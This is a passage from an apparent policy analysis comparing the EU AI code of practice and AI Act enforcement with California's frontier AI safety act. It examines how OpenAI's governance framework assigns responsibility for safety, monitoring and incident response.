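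The code also makes better use of early warnings. A company must reconsider its framework when a near miss suggests that a model's risks are unacceptable, and its incident reports must include related patterns, such as data on near misses. OpenAI's observations in late May and on 27 June might have qualified, but the company would have had to recognise them as near misses, and its on-call staff had attributed the June activity to a normal test.

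### What is enforceable in December 2026

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission has only been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate models, order corrections and restrict a model's sale. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The code remains voluntary, so the legal basis for a fine is the Act.

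In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treated the incidents at AI laboratories as the first test of these powers. Staffing is an obvious weakness. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the Commission's evaluation unit had 36 people in late July. The chairs who led drafting of the safety chapter had wanted 100 people in the AI Office's safety unit.

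California's act has been in force since January 2026. Only the attorney general can sue, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which legislators cut from $10 million. In September the Midas Project, a watchdog, said OpenAI had released its Astra models without publishing risk assessments it had promised, including one for loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). That month the attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation because of the Hugging Face incident, and he then served OpenAI with a subpoena (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). An incident can therefore lead to an investigation even if the company does not have to report it.

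More rules may follow. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the act, which it had once opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). On 18 September, Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend measures on independent verification, auditors inside companies, emergency shutdown and wider incident reporting. The recommendations were due in mid-November, but they are not law. Two other Californian laws regulate or accredit AI auditors, but neither requires any developer to hire one (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). New York and Illinois have also enacted frontier laws, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

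### OpenAI's answer

On 28 May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how it meets both sets of rules. The section on responsibility, which is less than a page long, makes OpenAI OpCo LLC responsible for complying with California's act and OpenAI Ireland Limited for complying with the European code. The Irish company's board exercises "systemic risk oversight" for EU purposes. An appendix of the *Preparedness Framework* gives more detail on release decisions.

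OpenAI clearly assigns only one of the code's four responsibilities, oversight. The Irish board, which has that role, fits the code's wording, though the people who train and test the models work for executives elsewhere in the group. Material changes to the framework also go to the Safety and Security Committee, whose members are probably better informed than the board.

To find out who is responsible, a reader has to follow the governance framework's reference to the *Preparedness Framework*, which leaves release decisions to the chief executive or someone he designates. But OpenAI wrote the *Preparedness Framework* for much larger harms than the governance framework, which starts at roughly California's threshold. Manipulation is also one of the code's four compulsory risks, yet to find out who would hold back a dangerously manipulative model, a reader has to consult the *Preparedness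 Framework*, which no longer tracks persuasion.

Who is responsible for support and monitoring is even less clear. The chief compliance officer, the general counsel, and the separate heads of safety, preparedness and security can all propose changes to the framework, but that is much less than being responsible for a risk.

OpenAI's later reorganisation put the safety teams under research. This fits the code's idea of ownership quite well, because the research chief answers for risks that research creates, but it does not provide a monitor from outside research. The compliance officer or the general counsel could fill that role, though the framework does not give either of them the job of assessing risks.

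For assurance, OpenAI lists outside audits and certifications of its security. On catastrophic risk, it says only that it "may" seek outside opinions in addition to its own legal and compliance reviews. Its November agreements with four outside assessors are firmer. The section on responsibility does not mention staff or budgets.

OpenAI has a fair defence in Europe, where the published document is only a summary. The code requires the full framework to describe how the company allocates responsibility, and OpenAI must give it to the AI Office unredacted. The full framework may include the missing names. But in California, the published document is the framework itself. OpenAI probably still satisfies that part of the act, because it requires little more than a general description of governance practices.

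### The kinds of safety the rules leave out

| Kind of work | European code | California's act | Other law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust and safety | Manipulation is compulsory; sexual images are only an example to consider | Outside the act, short of catastrophe | The Digital Services Act and the EU's "nudification" ban |
| Deployment safety engineering | Concerns models, though assessments should consider the systems around them | Outside the act, short of catastrophe | The AI Act's rules on high-risk systems |
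| Alignment and catastrophic-risk work | Central | Central | Few detailed rules |
| Weight security | Included, even against the model itself | Included for unreleased weights | Criminal and trade-secret law |

Both sets of rules put alignment, catastrophic-risk work and weight security in one framework, which is useful at companies where these teams have separate managers. They mostly leave the older kinds of safety work to other laws. A signatory to the European rules has to consider child abuse material and non-consensual intimate images when it lists possible risks. But a risk counts as systemic only if it is specific to the most advanced capabilities, and much weaker models can also produce this material, so the company could reasonably remove it from the list.

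Ordinary accidents have the weakest coverage for now. The EU has postponed its rules for high-risk systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. If a chatbot recommended a wrong dose that seriously harmed a patient, the code might require the provider to report it within 15 days, but the chapter would not necessarily have required anyone to prevent it.

### Clear owners or more paperwork?

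Supporters of California's approach see the documents as a way to get evidence. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi and colleagues (2026), argues that AI changes too fast for detailed rules, so the state should let companies design their own precautions and then check their claims. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the American advocacy group ARI, objects that the act gives the state no systematic way to check those claims, so enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The two sides partly agree, because Ziosi and colleagues also want better evaluation and fuller information on serious incidents.

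The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI of breaking a promise because these documents put the promise in writing, and California can fine a company for breaking its own framework. But the risk of accusations and fines gives companies a reason to promise little. If OpenAI had written that a named officer must approve every restart after a security incident, the restart of 7 July could have been a violation. A statement that it maintains "internal governance structures and practices" is very hard to violate.

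The European code has less of this problem, since a signatory has to address all four responsibilities. It also covers operational managers in charge of particular research, who rank below the executives. But the code lets several executives share ownership, so it would allow OpenAI's division of safety and security between two of them. A company could therefore assign every responsibility and still have nobody who is required to coordinate safety with security.

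The AI Office can check whether the lines of responsibility are followed in practice by asking about a particular decision. Signatories must keep track of their key risk management decisions and provide the information on request. At OpenAI, the Office could start by asking who approved the restart on 7 July and what that person knew.
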